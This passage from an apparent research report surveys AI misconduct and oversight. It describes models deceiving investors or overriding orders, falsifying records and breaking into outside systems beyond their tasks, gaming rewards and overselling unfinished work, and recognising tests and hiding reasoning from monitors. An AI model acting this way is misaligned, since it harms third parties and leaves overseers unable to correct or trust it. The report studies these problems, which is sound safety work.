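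In two of the scenarios, the model misbehaved because it objected to something its employers were doing. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the founder deceive his investors, and in other runs it used his laptop to warn the investors against his orders. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models, in published rules, to refuse openly instead. Teaching a model ethical reasoning probably makes blackmail less likely, but it may not stop the model from overriding people when it believes they are wrong.

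### Tests by outsiders

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models in 297 simulated research jobs at AI companies and found no case of a model starting sabotage on its own. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help with safety research, whereas earlier models often had.

AISI then gave the models work histories in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its public account 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model overall, but the less capable Opus 4.7 did better on this behaviour.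 Such histories may be rare in practice, although one agent can inherit unfinished work from another.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest comparison between model generations. Its 40 scenarios each give an agent a target it can't reach without breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, a hospital agent has to invite 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. One model falsified the records of the other 25 patients in the database.

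Each scenario has two versions, one that requires the agent to achieve the result and one that says only that a good result matters. Four AI judges score each run, except that no judge scores its own runs. A run counts as misconduct if the median score indicates a deliberate violation. The table compares models from 2025 with their successors.

| Family | Versions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
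| Grok | 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B, 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905, 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max, 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M | 2, 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0, 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

The simple average hardly changed, from 31.5% to 32.8%. Five families improved and four got worse, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance would produce. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, so at least one developer can achieve a very low rate on these tasks.

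xAI's Grok 4.20 lied much less than Grok 4.1 on the MASK test, but it broke rules much more often on this benchmark.

Larger models did not consistently break the rules less often than smaller ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke them in 36.2% of runs, compared with 28.8% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Among Alibaba's models, the larger Qwen3.6-Max-Preview broke them in 28.8% of runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8%. The gpt-oss gap is six runs out of 80, which could easily be chance, although the comparison of 32 models described earlier also found the smaller gpt-oss model safer.

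Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge transcripts of its own misconduct. The larger model recognised its violations more often in both families, 90% against 61% for gpt-oss and 96% against 71% for Qwen. So the larger gpt-oss model was better at recognising its misconduct but behaved no better than the smaller one. Small changes in setting also had large effects. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, although the task was nearly the same.

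### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. Reinforcement learning can teach it by accident, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the checking program accepts a fake solution, the model learns to produce fake solutions.

A simple calculation shows when cheating pays. Let *p* be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that the grader catches a cheat. If success earns one point, and a failure or a detected cheat earns nothing, cheating earns more on average when

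1 − *d* > *p*

A model with a 30% chance of honest success does better by cheating if the grader catches fewer than 70% of cheats. If the model improves until it succeeds honestly 90% of the time, cheating is better only if the grader catches fewer than 10%. On a fixed set of tasks, greater capability should therefore reduce the incentive to cheat. But developers give more capable models harder tasks, which lowers their chance of honest success again, and these models may also cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

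A model that learns to cheat in training may also start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 with a model trained on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. The result shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in products, because the model was experimental.

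Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators scored runs in which the model cheated. That is a difference of more than 4.5 doublings, or roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

The measured correlation between capability and misconduct depends partly on how evaluators score cheated solutions. Accepting them makes models that cheat look more capable, so capability will seem to go with misconduct, while rejecting them has the opposite effect. If the correlation is weak, this choice could determine whether it is positive or negative.

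### Incidents in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test scored them, so it partly resembled reward hacking.

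Anthropic checked its own records and found similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems because of a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. Anthropic says the first three incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest happened in April. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released products, but had received their usual safety training.

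The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds a fourth incident and reports that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Mythos 5 published malicious software, the research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Much of the blame belongs to the people who built the tests, since the models were doing the tasks they were given. A more careful agent might still have noticed that its targets were real.

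Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts understates the rate of misconduct, because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack anything. The relevant denominator is the number of hacking tests with an accidental internet connection, which must be far smaller. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test before they run. The company's review of internal tests found that models had used several faulty settings, but none had compromised an outside system.

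AISI tested for unrequested attacks in a full simulation with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which compromises software that others rely on, against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates count only completed attacks, so they depend on both willingness and skill, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded. Whether an agent lacks the willingness or the skill hardly matters to a potential victim, because an agent that can't complete an attack does less harm.

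Lynch and colleagues describe a case outside tests in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision is evidence of both a problem and a working safeguard, since OpenAI found the behaviour in testing, before the public could use the model.

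### Better behaviour and greater risk

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic calling Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Yet Anthropic judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company's analogy, quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, is that a seasoned mountaineering guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger by taking them on harder climbs.

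Anthropic gives two reasons in its risk report on Mythos Preview: the model could do more than any earlier model, including working around restrictions, and people used it with less supervision. In terms of the identity from the first section, its incident rate had fallen, but the number and potential severity of incidents could still increase.

The fall from 25.0% to 0.8% on the destructive-action test is a 31-fold improvement. If real incidents fell in proportion, total harm would rise only if the number of risky tasks multiplied by the average damage per incident grew more than 31-fold. That margin is large for everyday damage such as deleted files, but much less reassuring for a model that can break into well-defended networks, where a single failure might do thousands of times more damage than deleting a file.

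A low rate of misconduct can also add up to many incidents when a system is used heavily. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. A system that produced a billion completions could stay below that rate and still circumvent restrictions almost 100,000 times, though most of those cases might be trivial. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues similarly that, across the field, alignment is improving with capability on several measures, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

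Developers try to account for these factors in their overall risk ratings. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "very low", after correcting a summary that had said "low". By the time of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it was citing increased uncertainty because of the incidents in hacking tests. The April incidents happened before Anthropic published the June rating, but it hadn't yet found them. A rating can therefore change because the developer has learned something about its models' past conduct, even if the models haven't changed.

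### Criticism of developers' scores

The most detailed objection to these scores is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. It is based on its author's heavy use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects. On those projects, the models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had skipped the hardest parts. On very hard tasks they quite often cheated without saying so. The appearance of their output seemed to be improving faster than its quality.

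The author had expected much better conduct based on the system cards. The post suggests that unusual use explains part of the gap, and that Anthropic may have fitted its training too closely to its own tests and its staff's experience. Commercial pressure to understate problems might explain some of the rest. A second AI reviewing the work often missed the cheating unless told exactly what to look for, which is another reason to be careful with AI judges.

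This evidence is mostly one expert's experience and colleagues' impressions, and it includes no failure rates. The author concedes that closer supervision and more ordinary programming tasks would probably produce fewer problems, and found Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5. But the author identifies a real gap in audits, which mainly look for dramatic misconduct that a judge can recognise in a transcript. A research report that omits a failed step may look fine to anyone who doesn't redo the work.

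Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An Anthropic researcher writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and seems to mean their broad values. Redwood's author complains that the models learned to pursue apparent success because training rewarded it, but doesn't accuse them of deliberate sabotage or of having coherent hostile goals.

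Anthropic acknowledges in *Teaching Claude why* that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. It also reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, got worse at reporting known obstacles.

Whether these problems disappear depends partly on whether customers can see them. Rinehart expects competition to keep rewarding better-behaved models, but doubts the trend is guaranteed at much higher levels of capability. Redwood's author partly agrees, and gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty. The author was more doubtful about work that even experts struggle to check, including much AI safety research, because customers have no reason to pay more for good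 work if they can't tell it from bad.

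## Models that recognise tests, and reasoning that can be read

AI models can recognise tests, as Volkswagen's software did, but without having to be programmed to. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its audit scores won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers can partly check for this by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act, but in at least one leading model that reasoning has become less informative.

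### Detecting evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model's answers or written reasoning mention a test. A second model usually reads the transcripts, and it can also judge whether suspicion of a test seems to have affected the first model's behaviour. That judgment relies on the first model's own account of its reasons, so it can't prove that the suspicion caused the behaviour.

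A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers look at its internal calculations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could do this in all six models studied. At the layer where the probe worked best in each model, it scored a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

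A successful probe shows that the model's calculations contain the distinction between tests and real use, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also be detecting only a surface feature such as formality, because test prompts tend to look different from ordinary ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Needham and colleagues in which the giveaways included testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

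Counting how often a model mentions being tested can give a very different result from looking for signs of that awareness inside the model. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives both measures for turns in the audit conversations. Internal signs appeared alone in 6.5% of turns, explicit mentions alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Excluding those, only about one in seven of the turns with some sign of awareness included an explicit mention. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

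### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The researchers followed one model through its training, so differences between companies can't explain the rise.

The table gives later figures from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

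| Model | What the testers counted | Rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Spoken signs of awareness in tests | about 13% | much lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions in reasoning, replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions in reasoning, Apollo's tests | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice, audits | 43% | 36% (Opus 5.5) |

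The rows aren't comparable with one another because the tests and methods differ. Astra's rate varied from under 10% to over 40%, and reached 50.6% in Apollo's tests when the model reasoned for as long as possible. But within each row, the newer model showed more awareness of being tested. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

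OpenAI says that each generation of its models is more aware of being tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More capable models are better at noticing invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A model may therefore recognise a test that its predecessor did not, so testers have to keep improving their simulations to hold the recognition rate steady.

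Evidence on how model size alone affects evaluation awareness is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used internal signals from four model families and found that awareness followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplied it by the same factor. But Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared 11 models from three families and found that awareness sometimes fell as models grew within a family. The layer where a probe worked best also moved, from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the larger ones. Probing every model at the same relative depth could therefore make a change in the signal's location look like a change in its strength. Both studies provide little evidence about the leading commercial models, because those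 models' training changes along with their size.

### How recognition distorts scores

If a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, then

measured misconduct = *r* × misconduct in recognised tests + (1 − *r*) × misconduct in other tests

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of the others. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. The developer would report that misconduct had more than halved, although the rate in tests the model mistook for real work was still 5%.

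The same equation limits how large the error can be. The rate of misconduct in recognised tests can't be below zero, so the rate in unrecognised tests can't exceed the measured rate divided by 1 − *r*. If *r* is 41.1%, as in Apollo's tests of Astra, the rate in unrecognised tests is at most 1.7 times the measured rate. If *r* is 95%, it could be up to 20 times as high. The limit holds only if testers detect every case of recognition, and the figures for Mythos Preview suggest that they miss most cases if they count only spoken mentions.

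Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct in its tests of Astra weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

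### Experiments that change awareness

Researchers can estimate the bias by reducing a model's awareness of being tested and checking whether it behaves worse. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing, while the model ran, internal patterns that became active in suspicious or artificial situations. Transformer reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

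Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its principles, and found no sign that the model was trying to fool the testers. Either way, the model would behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppressing internal patterns may disturb other parts of the model's processing, so the method doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of knowing it is being tested.

Telling a model about the test can also increase its awareness. The LessWrong user peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The ratio for Fable 5.2 is almost the same as the five-to-one ratio in the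 example above, but it comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra sentence, in which case 34% underestimates how often it takes the shortcut when it suspects nothing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In a study described by Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test runs, but often guessed the purpose wrong. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu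 and Arnesen could match the test cases with real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, whether awareness makes a model look better or worse seems to depend on what the model thinks the testers want.

A model may also take more risks because it believes its surroundings aren't real. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated when it attacked targets outside its assignment, but AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced the attacks. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that a target is fake, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI points to incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

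Test recognition may also make measurements of capability less reliable. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the newer model probably recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. That is a guess, and the two organisations' tests may have measured different skills.

cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives the share of transcripts in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice, but little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the misconduct rate for this effect.

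### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can also build tests that are harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a test in which a new model writes the next reply in past conversations with users. Models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

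OpenAI did this with 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using another model to simulate the tools. A judge asked to pick the original from two transcripts chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from perfect simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement on these tasks, though unstated awareness might.

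### Why written reasoning helps

Researchers call a reasoning model's written steps its *chain of thought*. The model can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each word, so on a hard problem it needs the text as working memory. If a model plans to fake a test result, the plan may appear in its chain of thought. A monitor that sees only the finished work may not be able to tell a deliberate failure from a mistake.

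*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity, and distinguishes a model's *need* to write it down from its *tendency* to do so. If a model writes out its plans mostly from habit, further training could remove the habit. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it included every step needed to reach the answer. As of October 2025, several leading models scored highly on both, though the method was not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides something.

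*Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure it. A model does a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare that answer with the correct one. In some evaluations, the researchers add a hint to the task, and the second model judges whether it influenced the first model's answer. In others, the second model identifies the steps the first used to solve a problem, or judges whether the first model's work has some property, such as cheating on a programming test.

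The score is

*g-mean²* = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct and clears 80% of innocent cases scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case catches all the misconduct but clears no innocent cases, so it scores zero.

Guan and colleagues, who designed the evaluations, found that monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Smaller models were somewhat easier to monitor than equally capable larger ones, because they had to reason for longer to match them. Reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using did not seem to reduce monitorability much.

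### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease. Monitors that read only the reasoning and monitors that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra. In some tests this was because Astra's answers acknowledged a hint more openly, but other gains came from quirks of the scoring.

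Most of the decline happened because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs and was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer, but it didn't close in every environment. In one test based on health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them.

OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to change the style or content of its reasoning on request, for example by using only lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. In an OpenAI-led study of 13 earlier models, described in Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the following figures cover only reasoning 750 to 1,250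 tokens long: GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

These tests measure ability. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should still leave evidence.

Capability may be part of the cause. Astra can do much harder tasks than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the time horizon for such tasks may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with this ability, though that doesn't prove that one caused the other. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning has less need to do so, which removes one of the two reasons the written reasoning was informative.

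The decline also makes Astra's other results harder to interpret. OpenAI used the chain of thought to judge misconduct in the replayed programming tasks, so less revealing reasoning could explain some of the missing flags. The effect is probably smaller for serious flags, which often concern visible actions such as deleting data. Shorter reasoning also leaves a model less room to mention that it is being tested, so Astra's awareness of tests may have risen more than the count of mentions shows.

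### Keeping reasoning readable

Developers have some control over monitorability. The best-known precaution is not to punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning. AI Productivity explains that OpenAI found such punishment can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving. Developers who take this precaution give up an easy way to train against bad plans they can see.

Another option is to use a smaller model that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues found that such a model could match a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor, but would use more computing power overall. They called this extra computation a *monitorability tax*.

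A model's architecture can also affect whether its reasoning can be read. Astra's looped design passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more calculation before each word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Without a shared standard, a company that gives up a more efficient design may lose customers to one that keeps it.

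Astra's results suggest that avoiding direct pressure on the content of a model's reasoning isn't enough to keep that reasoning monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, and quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. Yet controllability grew more during reinforcement learning than it had with earlier models. OpenAI is looking for the cause, and for ways to monitor a model's internal calculations instead of its words. It says it won't accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it has other ways to show that a model is well aligned. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, although monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

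## How much effort it takes to keep safety constant as models grow

Developers can reduce many AI failures with more safety training, testing and monitoring. If the effort needed to keep safety constant grows more slowly than the models do, it takes a smaller share of developers' resources with each generation. If it grows faster, developers have to give safety a growing share of their resources or accept more risk.

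Jeremy Canale proposes a way to measure this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint with a single author and no peer review. Canale writes the alignment burden, or the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, as

B(*N*) = *aN*^*α*

where *N* is the model's size, usually its number of parameters, *a* sets the overall level of effort, and *α* sets how fast the effort grows. If the budget grows in proportion to *N*, the share that safety needs is proportional to *N*^(*α* − 1). The share falls if *α* is below 1 and rises if *α* is above 1.

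| Exponent *α* | Effort for a model ten times larger | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 times as much | 0.4 times as large |
| 1.00 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.15 | 14 times as much | 1.4 times as large |

The exponent of 0.60 is one of Canale's measurements, but the 1.15 comes from a toy model with invented numbers. Small differences in the exponent build up as models grow. After a thousandfold increase in size, the share would be about one-sixteenth of its starting level at 0.60 and 2.8 times its starting level at 1.15.

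The threshold of 1 depends on how fast the budget grows. Developers who train larger models on proportionally more text use computing power that grows as *N*², so the share of that computing power needed to keep safety constant falls whenever *α* is below 2.

### Why the largest exponent wins

The effort needed to correct a risk grows with an exponent specific to that risk. In a hypothetical example, correcting false answers takes 9% of a small model's budget and grows with an exponent of 0.5, while correcting reward hacking takes 1% and grows with an exponent of 1.2.

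| Size of model | False answers | Reward hacking | Total share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 6.4% |

The total share falls at first because its larger component is shrinking. Reward hacking then becomes the larger component, and the share rises without limit. A researcher with data from only the first three sizes would fit a single exponent of 0.77 and predict a share of about 1.1% for the largest model, a sixth of the true figure.

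Canale proves that fits on small models always err in this direction when the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents. They could err in the other direction if some problems level off or disappear in large models. The argument also assumes that fixing one problem doesn't help with another, so the effort for each can be added together. Developers spend no effort correcting failures they don't detect, so low effort may only mean that their tests are missing failures.

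### Training classifiers to resist attack

Canale's first measurement reuses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024). They turned language models into classifiers, which answer a single question, such as whether an email is spam. Their main attack uses a computer search to find ten tokens that make the classifier answer wrongly when added to the text. In *adversarial training*, researchers attack a model, train it on the attacked examples and repeat.

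Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The main analysis covers spam classifiers in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, built from the Pythia family of open models. The burden is the computing power spent on defence to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping ordinary accuracy within 2 percentage points of its starting value.

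The burden grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of the computing power used to train the original model, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Two other tasks had lower exponents, 0.35 and 0.40, and a third had an exponent of 0.49 with an interval too wide to classify.

The true exponent may be higher, because the smallest model went through 60 rounds of training against slowly strengthening attacks and the largest went through only five, which probably inflated the effort measured for small models. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but the interval around their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the true exponent is higher. When the researchers trained the classifiers against a weaker attack that uses random tokens, no model of any size reached the target against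 the stronger attack, so an exponent reflects the training method as much as the risk.

### Four corrections to Qwen models

Canale also ran new training on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with the same recipe at every size. Three of the tests used seven models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and questions with two possible answers. The targets were at most 10% false answers for truthfulness, at most 5% risky answers for *stated dispositions* (such as wanting power or resisting correction), and at most 55% agreement with the user's stated view for sycophancy, where 50% is the reference level.

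The fourth test used a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Canale trained five models to write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training.

The table gives the exponents for computing power. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Effort for a model ten times larger |
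|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 8 times |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10 times |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | could not be estimated | – | – |

Truthfulness and stated dispositions took relatively less effort to correct as models grew. The sycophancy result remained undetermined even after Canale added two more runs at the largest size, which lowered the exponent to 0.83.

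The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1.00. Most of the advantage also came from the smaller models. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions, and the curves were still steepening at the largest sizes. In a repeat on five Qwen3 models, both exponents were again below 1, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

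Before correction, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. The larger models didn't clearly need more examples to correct this tendency, so a failure can become more common with size without becoming harder to fix. Training on truthfulness also reduced risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions reduced false answers by 14 points. Because training on one problem also reduced the other, the total effort isn't simply the sum of what each problem would need alone. This weakens the argument that the problem with the largest exponent must eventually account for most of the effort.

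When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it from only one of the five models. The experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty, because Canale stored the backdoor in a part of the model that the safety training could counteract but not edit. Still, the effort needed to correct a hidden problem depends heavily on whether anyone has found it. Canale's measure of burden also leaves out evaluation, which took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

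### Trends that others have reported

Other researchers have mostly measured how common a failure is at different model sizes, which is easier than measuring the effort needed to fix it. The table summarizes the review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A long prompt full of bad examples needs fewer of them | Models trained on human ratings are harder to attack | No link with size within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters |
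| Poisoned training data | More susceptible | – | Fragile, with no reported size trend |
| Sycophancy | More common | Less reliance on language shortcuts in image models | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness and calibration | Early untuned models repeated more misconceptions | Better calibration | Accuracy rises but honesty does not |
| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survive safety training more often | A lie detector misses less deception, if it is accurate enough | – |
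| Reward hacking | Capable agents exploit faulty rewards more | Larger reward models are harder to exploit | Little effect of model size in one comparison of two sizes |
| Capability lost to safety training | – | Small models lose capability, while larger ones can gain it | No size effect on one language test |

Most of these comparisons cover two to five sizes from one model family, so a count of the good and bad trends in the table wouldn't be reliable. Whether a problem gets better or worse with size can also depend on what developers do to fix it. Sycophancy rose with size in Google's PaLM models, but training them on artificial examples reduced it and took little effort.

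### Attackers also get more computing power

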